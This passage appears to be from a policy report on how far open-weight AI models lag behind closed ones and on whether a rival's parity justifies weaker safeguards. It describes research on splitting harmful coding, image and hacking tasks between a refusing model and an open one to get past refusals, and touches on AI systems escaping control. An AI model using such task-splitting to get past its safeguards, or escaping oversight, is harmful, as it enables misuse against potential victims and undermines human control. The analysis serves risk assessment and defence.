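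Whether an open-weight model appears to lag at all can depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had earlier found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but CAISI rated it below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A developer that had tied its threshold for a review to CyberGym would have had to re-examine its cyber rating in August 2026, but might not have if it had used ExploitBench.

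The leading companies' real head start is probably longer than the published lags, because some closed models are not available to the public. Anthropic, for example, considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A frontier developer can correct for this when measuring its own lead, since it knows when it trained each model and can run the open-weight rival on its private tests.

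### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can also widen the lag on purpose. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro got better at hacking as training continued, though the company had not set out to make a hacking model. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The company aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

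Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. On its internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the released model 81.0%, and K3 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but undid only a small part of the improvement since K3.

The removal also did not determine how much hacking ability was freely available. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the highest-scoring model could use that one instead.

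Moonshot's comparison does not show how easily someone could restore the missing skill. An attacker could train the published weights on security material, much of which is public, and the model's strong general coding ability might make this quick. A useful test would give a skilled team a fixed budget for such training and then measure the score again. The internal test also covers only single flaws, not attacks on whole networks. AISI's December result partly addresses this limitation but is not reassuring, because the filtered model still matched the best closed models of June. That is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

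### Parity in one ability and not in another

Two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 show why a claim of parity has to specify the ability. GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months in hacking, on CAISI's measure, and by about six months in overall ability. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far below the leading models in the joint hacking test. A developer would have been wrong to lower its cyber rating because K3 had nearly caught up on general tests.

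The Decoder suggests that K3's pattern may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few examples of such hacking. This is only a hypothesis, and Interconnects rejects distillation as the main reason Z.ai has kept up with the frontier.

There seems to be no published series of estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in biology, as there is from AISI for hacking. AISI has compared the best models with experts since 2023. On its open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. The results do not show when open-weight models reached the same levels. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered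 sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions could look dangerous.

The nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This suggests that the lag in biology is short, but a combined figure for both subjects is too coarse for a biology rating. General science tests don't help much either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology and other sciences, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and between 90.9% and 95.5% for three leading closed models. The test can't separate models that all score above 90%, and answering questions is only part of laboratory work. OpenAI's 2025 tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models did address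 biological misuse, but those models are now well behind the frontier.

There is even less evidence on whether open-weight models can carry out AI research on their own. This ability matters for a developer's rating because a model that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities sooner. AISI has tested frontier models on simplified research tasks but has not published a lag for open-weight models. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including research design and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that none of the models reliably met Epoch's standards and that open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks. These results suggest a substantial gap but don't measure it in months, and the tasks came from a group that studies AI rather than a company that builds it.

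Open-weight models compare more favourably on coding tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Coding is a large part of AI research, but choosing experiments and interpreting their results are different skills. Until someone measures those skills in both open-weight and closed models, a developer has no good basis for claiming parity in AI research and should mark the indicator as unknown in its risk register.

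### A constant lag with rising ability

If open-weight models stay the same distance behind closed ones, they are still improving just as fast. In December 2026, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July, but that the models anyone could download had become better at hacking.

The length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert, makes the effect easy to calculate. If this length doubles at a steady rate for closed models, and open-weight models follow at a constant lag, then at any moment:

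*open-weight task length = closed task length × 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)*

In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. If the best closed model can complete ten-hour tasks and open-weight models lag by six months, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about six hours. If that rate holds, the figures a year later are about 28 and 17 hours. The lag and the ratio between the two models are unchanged, but the freely available model can do tasks nearly three times as long as before.

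Yellow reports that AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. With a 4.7-month doubling time and the same six-month lag, the open-weight model would start at about four hours and reach 24 hours a year later. It would be further behind the closed model at every point than with the slower doubling time, but the freely available ability would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of threefold. Danger can therefore increase quickly even when the gap in scores is wide.

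The lag is more useful as a forecast. If a closed model crosses a capability threshold in April and the usual lag is four to seven months, a developer should expect an open-weight model to cross it between August and November. Defenders have some time to prepare before then. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By November K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview's successor on the new networks.

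A developer should therefore record both the lag and the highest score that any open-weight model has reached on a fixed set of tests. Between July and December 2026, a developer tracking only the lag in hacking would have had little reason to reopen the cyber entry in its register. But over roughly the same period, the score of Moonshot's best open-weight model on the company's own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%.

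## Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In the opening case, one colleague wanted to raise the cyber rating because absolute risk had gone up, and the other wanted to lower it because the marginal risk of the company's own model had gone down.

### The definitions and an example

Absolute risk is the total expected harm of a given kind over a stated period, whoever's model contributes to it. Marginal risk is the harm that one model or decision adds, compared with a stated baseline:

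*marginal risk = expected harm with the model or decision − expected harm in the baseline*

Marginal risk can be negative, for instance if a release helps defenders more than attackers. It also has no definite value until someone states the baseline.

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each attempt one attack a year. At first, the only useful model is closed and has safeguards, and each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the developer dropped the safeguards, each attempt's chance of success would rise to 1%, and the expected number to one a year. The safeguards therefore prevent an expected 0.8 successful attacks a year.

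A rival then publishes an open-weight model without safeguards, and any group that uses it has a 1% chance of success. Of the 100 groups, 75 switch to it and 25 stay with the closed model. The expected number of successes is now 0.75 among the groups that switch (75 × 1%) and 0.05 among those that stay (25 × 0.2%), or 0.80 in total.

| Expected successes a year | Before the open model | After the open model |
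|---|---|---|
| Closed model keeps its safeguards | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Closed model drops its safeguards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference the safeguards make | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The rival's release quadrupled the absolute risk but cut the marginal risk of dropping the closed model's safeguards from 0.80 to 0.20. Because the two risks moved in opposite directions, a single rating cannot show both that attacks succeed four times as often and that the safeguards now do less. The register therefore needs a figure for each. The absolute figure matters most to people who plan defences, and the marginal figure to people who decide how to protect the developer's own model.

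The marginal figure is smaller but still substantial. The safeguards prevent 0.20 successes a year, which is as many as the world faced in total each year before the open model arrived.

### The baselines in use

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines that developers could use: a world without AI models, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, human performance and a competitor's model. The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a developer assesses a new model that, without safeguards, gives each attempt a 1% chance of success. With invented figures for the alternatives, the comparison might look like this:

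| Baseline | Chance of success in the baseline | Difference with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | +0.9 points |
| Tools of 2023 | 0.15% | +0.85 points |
| Developer's previous model, without safeguards | 0.6% | +0.4 points |
| Rival's current open-weight model | 1% | 0 |
| Help from a human expert | 2% | −1 point |

The negative figure in the last row does not mean that the model makes anyone safer, because many criminal groups could use the model but few can hire such an expert. A human baseline is better for judging how able a model is than how much risk it adds. Even for judging ability, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly.

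The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the company can run it and the new model on the same tests. But the baseline moves with every release, so a series of modest improvements never shows up as a large one.

The zero in the row for the rival's model is also misleading, because it comes from comparing two models, whereas marginal risk is defined by comparing two states of the world. In the 100-group example, the open model was as useful to attackers as the closed model without safeguards, but dropping the safeguards still added 0.20 successes a year because 25 groups had not switched to the open model.

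*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type they use. A reader who sees "little marginal risk" in such a policy therefore can't tell whether the model adds little risk compared with a search engine or compared with other available AI models. Alaga and Chen want developers to name their baseline and to prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models before it becomes unacceptable.

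*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, draws a similar contrast between static and moving standards. Under a static standard, a company sets its limits at one date, such as 2023, and never adjusts them. Under a moving standard, it assesses what its model adds to everything available at the time. The Forum uses "marginal" only for the moving standard, although a comparison with 2023 also measures a difference from a baseline.

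A static standard is consistent, but the Forum worries that it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a war doubled the number of criminal groups, a developer who simply compared current harm with the harm recorded in 2023 would attribute the increase to AI. The developer can address this objection by fixing only the tools at their 2023 level and estimating what today's attackers could do with them against today's defences.

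A more serious weakness of the moving standard is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release appearing dangerous, and that a careless company can shift the baseline for everyone else.

### Kapoor and Bommasani's six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most influential method for estimating marginal risk. The method has six steps, and the paper applies it to the use of AI to find software flaws.

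The assessor first names the threat and the people behind it, in this case anyone from a lone hacker to a state. The assessor then describes the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Third, the assessor describes the existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for reporting flaws.

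The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. They also compared open release with closed release, and doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot this misuse, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. In this case, defenders could use the same models to check their own software. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions, which here include that defenders will keep better access than attackers to the best tools and will invest in using them.

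Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but people could adapt open image models to a particular victim, and others without special skills could then use them, often on an ordinary laptop. There were already victims, and plausible defences seemed hard to achieve.

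The conclusion about software flaws applies to early 2024. Open-weight models have since become able to carry out long attacks on simulated networks, so a developer could not base a rating on that conclusion today. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four contained no evidence about marginal risk. One had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people could already find such information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that these gaps did not make the studies wrong. The gaps mean that nobody had measured the marginal risk, not that it was small. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations of open-weight models still lack a systematic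 comparison with existing tools and closed models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh the risks of an open release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also does not set a level above which marginal risk is too high.

### GAMAB, the transport rule

European transport regulation has a comparative rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "on the whole at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. *Mixing mainline and urban systems* (Boucault, 2018) explains that the rule sets the maximum acceptable risk for both mainline and urban railways in France. The French transport safety office, STRMTG, applies the rule under the name GAME. Its *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME* (2022) traces the rule to a 2017 decree on guided public transport,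 and its *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to apply it to automated road vehicles that carry passengers.

GAMAB is a poor precedent for judging an AI model against its rivals, because it depends on the baseline already being safe, and in AI it is not. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) points out that the EU's method for assessing changes to railways presumes the current situation to be safe. That presumption is reasonable for a railway with a long safety record, but not for an open-weight model published four months ago without effective safeguards.

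In the 100-group example, a developer that used the open model as its reference could drop its own safeguards and still pass a GAMAB test, because attackers would have a 1% chance of success with either model. But the expected number of successes would rise from 0.80 to 1.00. GAMAB limits the risk of each system but not the total, so even among railways the number of accidents can grow as companies open more lines.

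Railway engineers also have a fixed limit. Van Veen describes three ways to show that a risk is acceptable under the EU method: following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly. Engineers who estimate the risk of a technical failure that could lead straight to a catastrophe can stop reducing it once the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours.

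Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. GAMAB would not justify such a request either, since it is meant to stop new systems from being worse than accepted ones.

### The case for marginal assessment

Safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, such as security researchers testing their own networks. Assessing marginal risk helps developers direct effort to where it prevents the most harm. In the example, the same safeguards prevented four times as many successful attacks before the open model's release as after it, so a developer with a fixed budget might now do better to spend part of it helping defenders.

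Williams and colleagues argue that marginal risk is also easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which makes their absolute probabilities very uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They often cannot measure how many decisions the process or the AI system gets right, but they can still compare the two.

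This advantage is smaller than it seems. A tester can establish that attackers succeed five times as often without safeguards as with them, without knowing how many attackers there are. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on marginal risk should refer to the amount of added harm rather than the percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. To turn "five times as often" into an amount of harm, the developer has to estimate the number of attackers and the damage they do, which are among the uncertain figures that make absolute risk hard to measure.

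The third argument concerns fairness to open-weight models. A determined person could misuse such a model, just as they could misuse a search engine or a textbook. A regulator that held a developer responsible for all the harm done with its open model would be blaming it for some harm that would have happened anyway. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of judging the risks of greater openness against existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. Tse and colleagues likewise see little added risk in an open model that offers only what is already cheap and easy to get. They recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models.

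### The case for a fixed limit, and why marginal risk needs one

People who might suffer an attack care about the total danger, whatever share each company contributes. Other industries therefore set limits that do not change when a competitor behaves badly. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

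Some dangers, such as a system escaping human control, exist only because of AI. If the baseline is a world without AI, the baseline harm from these dangers is zero, so an absolute limit and a marginal limit are the same. The two limits differ for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For these, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal limit, but they consider it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems.

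A developer cannot decide what to do from a limit on absolute risk alone. Suppose society would tolerate 0.50 successes a year in the 100-group example. Once the open model is out, the total is 0.80, and even perfect safeguards on the closed model would only reduce it to 0.75. The developer would still learn from comparing the total with the limit that the risk was unacceptable and that someone else had to act.

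Judging whether a marginal increase in risk is acceptable requires knowing the current total and the maximum tolerable total. Adding 0.20 successes a year might be acceptable if the total stood at 0.10 and the limit at 0.50, but would be hard to defend if the total were already 0.80. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers who use shifting and inconsistent baselines may fail to notice absolute risk rising across the industry.

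Koessler and colleagues report that US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. The separate limits worked because they added up to a total that the regulator accepted. If every AI developer chooses its own acceptable increase in risk, and measures it from whatever its rivals have already released, nobody controls the total risk.

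A regulator also cannot find the total risk by adding up the marginal risks that developers report. A discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers that each independently have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If any one of them were absent, it would be 96%, so each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. The three reports add up to 9.6 points, far below the total risk of 99.2%.

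Someone therefore has to set the tolerable total risk separately. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, but regulators have no standard figure to copy from other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, different industries and countries accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Until regulators set a figure for AI, a developer that calls a marginal risk acceptable should publish the total risk it has assumed.

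## Does a rival's parity justify weaker safeguards?

The colleague who wanted to lower the cyber rating in the opening case could take the reasoning a step further. If criminals can get the same help from the rival's model, the company might as well stop refusing them. At least six developers' safety policies left room for some version of this argument in October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues. Written out as premises, it runs as follows:

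- The rival's model matches the developer's own in the dangerous ability.
- The rival's safeguards are weaker.
- People who would misuse the developer's model know about the rival's and can switch to it cheaply.
- The two models together are no more useful to them than one.
- Weakening the developer's safeguards would therefore add little harm.
- Keeping the safeguards has a cost, so the developer should weaken them.

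Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes reason this way in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision, and the decision is whether to let another one start such work, not whether to let it relax its containment.

### Judging the rival's ability and safeguards

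Developers have trouble establishing what their own models can do. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. More than nine months later, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after running a large randomised trial, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy but was giving a personal view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI also lacked "definitive evidence" when it applied its safeguards for highly capable models to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent.

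In these cases the companies responded to doubt by adding protection. A developer that relies on a rival's parity may instead remove safeguards that still prevent a lot of harm, because it has overestimated the rival's model. In the earlier example of 100 criminal groups, where the two models were equally good, dropping the safeguards raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.80 to 1.00 a year. If the rival's model gives attackers only a 0.5% chance of success, not 1%, the expected number with safeguards is about 0.43. Dropping them raises it to 1.00, because the groups that had switched to the rival's model have a reason to come back. The added harm is then almost three times as large as the developer expected.

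A developer can limit this danger by running its own private tests on an open-weight rival. With a closed rival, it may have to rely on published results, which Williams and colleagues warn can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. This is less of a problem when developers agree to test each other's models, as they sometimes do.

A rival's safeguards are harder to judge than its model's capabilities. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and a model's answers don't reveal all of them. For example, a tester who gets a harmful answer from a closed model can't tell whether the company would have noticed a real criminal's account and closed it a day later. Williams and colleagues write that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company will often have too little information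 to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

This problem mostly disappears when the rival model is open-weight, unless its developer removed dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did. The first two premises are therefore much easier to establish for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Who would switch

Williams and colleagues question whether would-be attackers know which model is the most dangerous. Attackers might use a famous but less capable one, and if its developer had weakened the safeguards, they could succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Switching models can also be hard, particularly from a closed model that runs in a browser to a large open one that needs expensive hardware. Companies that host open models remove much of this obstacle, although they can screen their users.

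A popular product can greatly increase the output of harmful material that people could already make with other tools. Tools for making fake sexual images of real people had existed for years before the winter of 2025–26. In the nine days from December 31, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used a broader definition and included men and children, estimated just over three million. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The number of images Grok posted fell significantly after X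 restricted image-making to paying users on January 8.

Such tools were already easy to find in December, but xAI would have badly underestimated the harm if it had relied on that fact, because most of these users had probably never looked for a specialised tool. The case is weaker evidence about people who plan serious crimes, because a gang that expects to earn millions from a break-in will search harder than someone following a craze. Ease of use also explains only part of the surge, since Musk's own posts set it off.

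In the 100-group example, 25 groups stayed with the closed model, and dropping the safeguards raised each one's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, which added 0.20 successes a year. The increase would have been 0.04 if five groups had stayed and 0.40 if 50 had. A developer can get some idea of how many stayed from its own records. If it catches as many attempts at misuse after the rival's release as before, few of the people it worries about have left.

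### Experiments on combining models

An attacker can use several models together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested what happens when someone divides a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker open one that usually doesn't. They compared the results with those of each model working alone, both in a single attempt and with the task divided into steps. The second comparison matters because dividing a task might help even without another model.

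| Harmful task | Models | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 43% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Scripts for hacking | Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 2% | 11% | 22% |

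*Each figure for a model alone is the better of its two results.*

Pairing Opus with Llama gave the largest gain on the coding task, which had 300 test cases. Mistral 7B was already fairly successful alone, so the combination only doubled its success rate. Replacing either model with a stronger one generally raised the success rate. The tests had weaknesses, since a language model wrote the programming and hacking tasks and another graded the results. The models tested are also long out of date. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse detection, found that splitting up harmful tasks still works with some newer models but not others.

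These experiments count against the premise that two models are no more useful than one, but they are weaker evidence than the 43% suggests, because the weaker models were far from parity. An attacker with an open model that is just as capable and never refuses has less reason to use a second one. When Jones and colleagues combined two models from the same family, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, on the hacking scripts, the success rate was 13%, against 11% for Haiku alone, which is within the margin of error. At parity, the gain would have to come from the models having different strengths, such as one being better at finding flaws and the other at carrying out a long plan. The uneven results of open-weight models on hacking tests show that such differences are common.

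To include this effect in the 100-group example, suppose that once the closed model has no safeguards, 15 of the 75 groups that had switched use both models and succeed 2% of the time. Those 15 account for 0.30 successes a year, the other 60 for 0.60, and the 25 that never switched for 0.25. The total is 1.15, so dropping the safeguards adds 0.35 successes a year instead of 0.20.

This calculation assumes that the safeguards had kept the 15 groups from combining the models. In the experiments, the stronger model's refusals did not prevent combined use, because that model only had to do harmless parts of the work. If the 15 groups could already succeed 1.5% of the time this way, the total before the change would be 0.875, and dropping the safeguards would add 0.275. If they could already succeed 2% of the time, it would add only the original 0.20. Combined use therefore strengthens the case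 for safeguards only if the safeguards make it harder. Filters that check one request at a time may do little to prevent it, but monitoring an account's activity over weeks is more likely to reveal the whole task.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The parity argument is strongest for misuse by informed and capable people. A professional hacking team follows new releases, owns or rents the hardware it needs, and can retrain an open model for its purposes. If that model is as good at hacking as a closed one, the closed model's refusals do little to hinder the team. The argument is similarly strong for protection against theft, since a thief gains little by stealing weights that are no better than ones anyone can download.

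Accidents are different because the people harmed don't choose the more dangerous model. Williams and colleagues mention chatbots that give bad medical advice, contribute to mental illness or assist a suicide. Suppose that each year a model with weak safeguards seriously harms five in every million users, and one with strong safeguards harms one in a million. A careful developer has 50 million users and a careless rival has two million. Together their models harm 60 people a year. If the careful developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 260, and the increase of 200 would be the same if the rival didn't exist.

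The argument also fails for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. Each poorly controlled model is another chance for this to happen. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would raise the total risk further. Nobody has evidence of how likely that is, but the parity argument fails even without it.

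If a developer uses the same safeguards against several dangers, a rival's parity in hacking doesn't justify relaxing all those safeguards. For example, monitoring that detects hackers may also detect a model that is misbehaving on its own.

### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose developer A wrongly concludes that developer B has weak safeguards, and lowers its own. B then sees that A's safeguards are weak and lowers its own in response. A's belief has become true, and neither company has broken its policy. More generally, Williams and colleagues point out that a rule that compares each developer with its competitors lets the least responsible one set the standard for the industry, which is what is usually meant by a "race to the bottom" on safety.

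In principle, the same rule could raise standards again when the careless company improves. But if that company has published its weights, the old version remains available, and other developers can keep citing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies also set capability thresholds in different ways and with little justification, which can contribute to the same race. It therefore proposes common risk thresholds.

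There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks after a rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or take 1.5 steps for a higher immediate payoff and a greater chance of a later setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The data did not support the experiment's planned hypotheses, that the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The response to opponents emerged from a later exploratory analysis, so another experiment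 needs to confirm it. The players also bore the risk themselves, which AI developers mostly do not.

Competition does not have to weaken safeguards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster, and examines when their shared interest in avoiding one can lead them to hold back. If the danger is low enough, the model has no equilibrium in which two evenly matched firms pause permanently. This shared interest is probably weaker for ordinary cybercrime, because an attack on a hospital does not put AI developers out of business.

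Standards can also erode gradually. Suppose companies relax safeguards ten times, and each decision raises the total risk by 10%, which the company responsible considers small. After all ten, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). If every company measures only the latest step, none reports an increase above 10%. Measured from the original level, the increase would already be 61% after the fifth step. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, but adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, if society's defences cut the risk by 10% alongside each step, the total after ten steps would be slightly below its original level.

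### Legal responsibility for a shared harm

A court may also reject the reasoning of a company that weakens its safeguards because of a rival. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and a developer could answer that the attacker would simply have used another model. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that its precautions alone would not have saved the worker, because four of the five mines would have had to take them. Some jurisdictions nevertheless hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped to cause.

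The analogy fits best when several models contributed to the same injury, such as a fake sexual image made with one program and altered with another. It does not fit an attack in which the criminal used only the rival's model. A developer that removed its safeguards is in a particularly weak position, since it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the country and the facts of the case.

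### The case against restraint by one company

Anthropic warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer study safety at the frontier. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A pause might also fail as a warning, because a developer may be unable for a long time to show that its models are either safe or dangerous, and others would accuse it of raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that this collective problem is real but fear that other companies will use it as an excuse.

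This is a strong case against promising to stop development whatever competitors do, but a much weaker one for removing a filter that already works. Karnofsky's main examples are defences against theft by states, which might require years of delay, while Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Karnofsky says those protections also took work across many departments and drew complaints from customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and is unsure whether the effort was worth it. But Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions prepare a company for later regulation.

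Restraint by one company may also reduce risk even if others don't follow fully. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing towards very advanced AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 57% if one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three together, and to about 4% if a common rule binds all three. Acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter of that larger reduction. The figures are illustrative and concern the speed of research, not safeguards against misuse. They also depend on the other two companies slowing down somewhat in response, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky expects from some competitors.

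Another reason to relax safeguards is that they block some defenders, such as a hospital's security staff. In the 100-group example, dropping the safeguards would do more good than harm if it helped defenders cut every attacker's chance of success by more than a fifth. With the 15 groups that combine models, the cut would have to exceed 30%. A developer can get part of this benefit at less risk by exempting vetted users from its filters, but small organisations and volunteer programmers who need access may never apply.

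Safeguards may also prevent nothing. If all 100 groups had switched to the open model and none gained by using both models together, there would be one success a year with or without the closed model's safeguards. Parity can therefore justify relaxing a particular safeguard if the developer has tested the rival on the relevant ability, has evidence that the likely misusers have moved to it, and is not relying on the same safeguard against accidents or loss of control. It does not justify ending testing. Tse and colleagues recommend standardised tests and shared safety guidance even for open releases that only match the frontier.

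A company that would save money by weakening its safeguards is a poor judge of whether these conditions hold. Williams and Freund warn that a clause allowing a company to proceed when it adds little risk encourages it to argue that the increase is small even when it isn't. Anthropic's earlier policy implied a costly pause if a model crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky felt a strong incentive to conclude that the company's models lacked the dangerous abilities. A developer may thus be tempted to underrate its own models to avoid a strict rule, or to overrate its rivals' models to qualify for an exception. Someone without a stake in the result should check both assessments.

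## What developers' policies and the EU code allow

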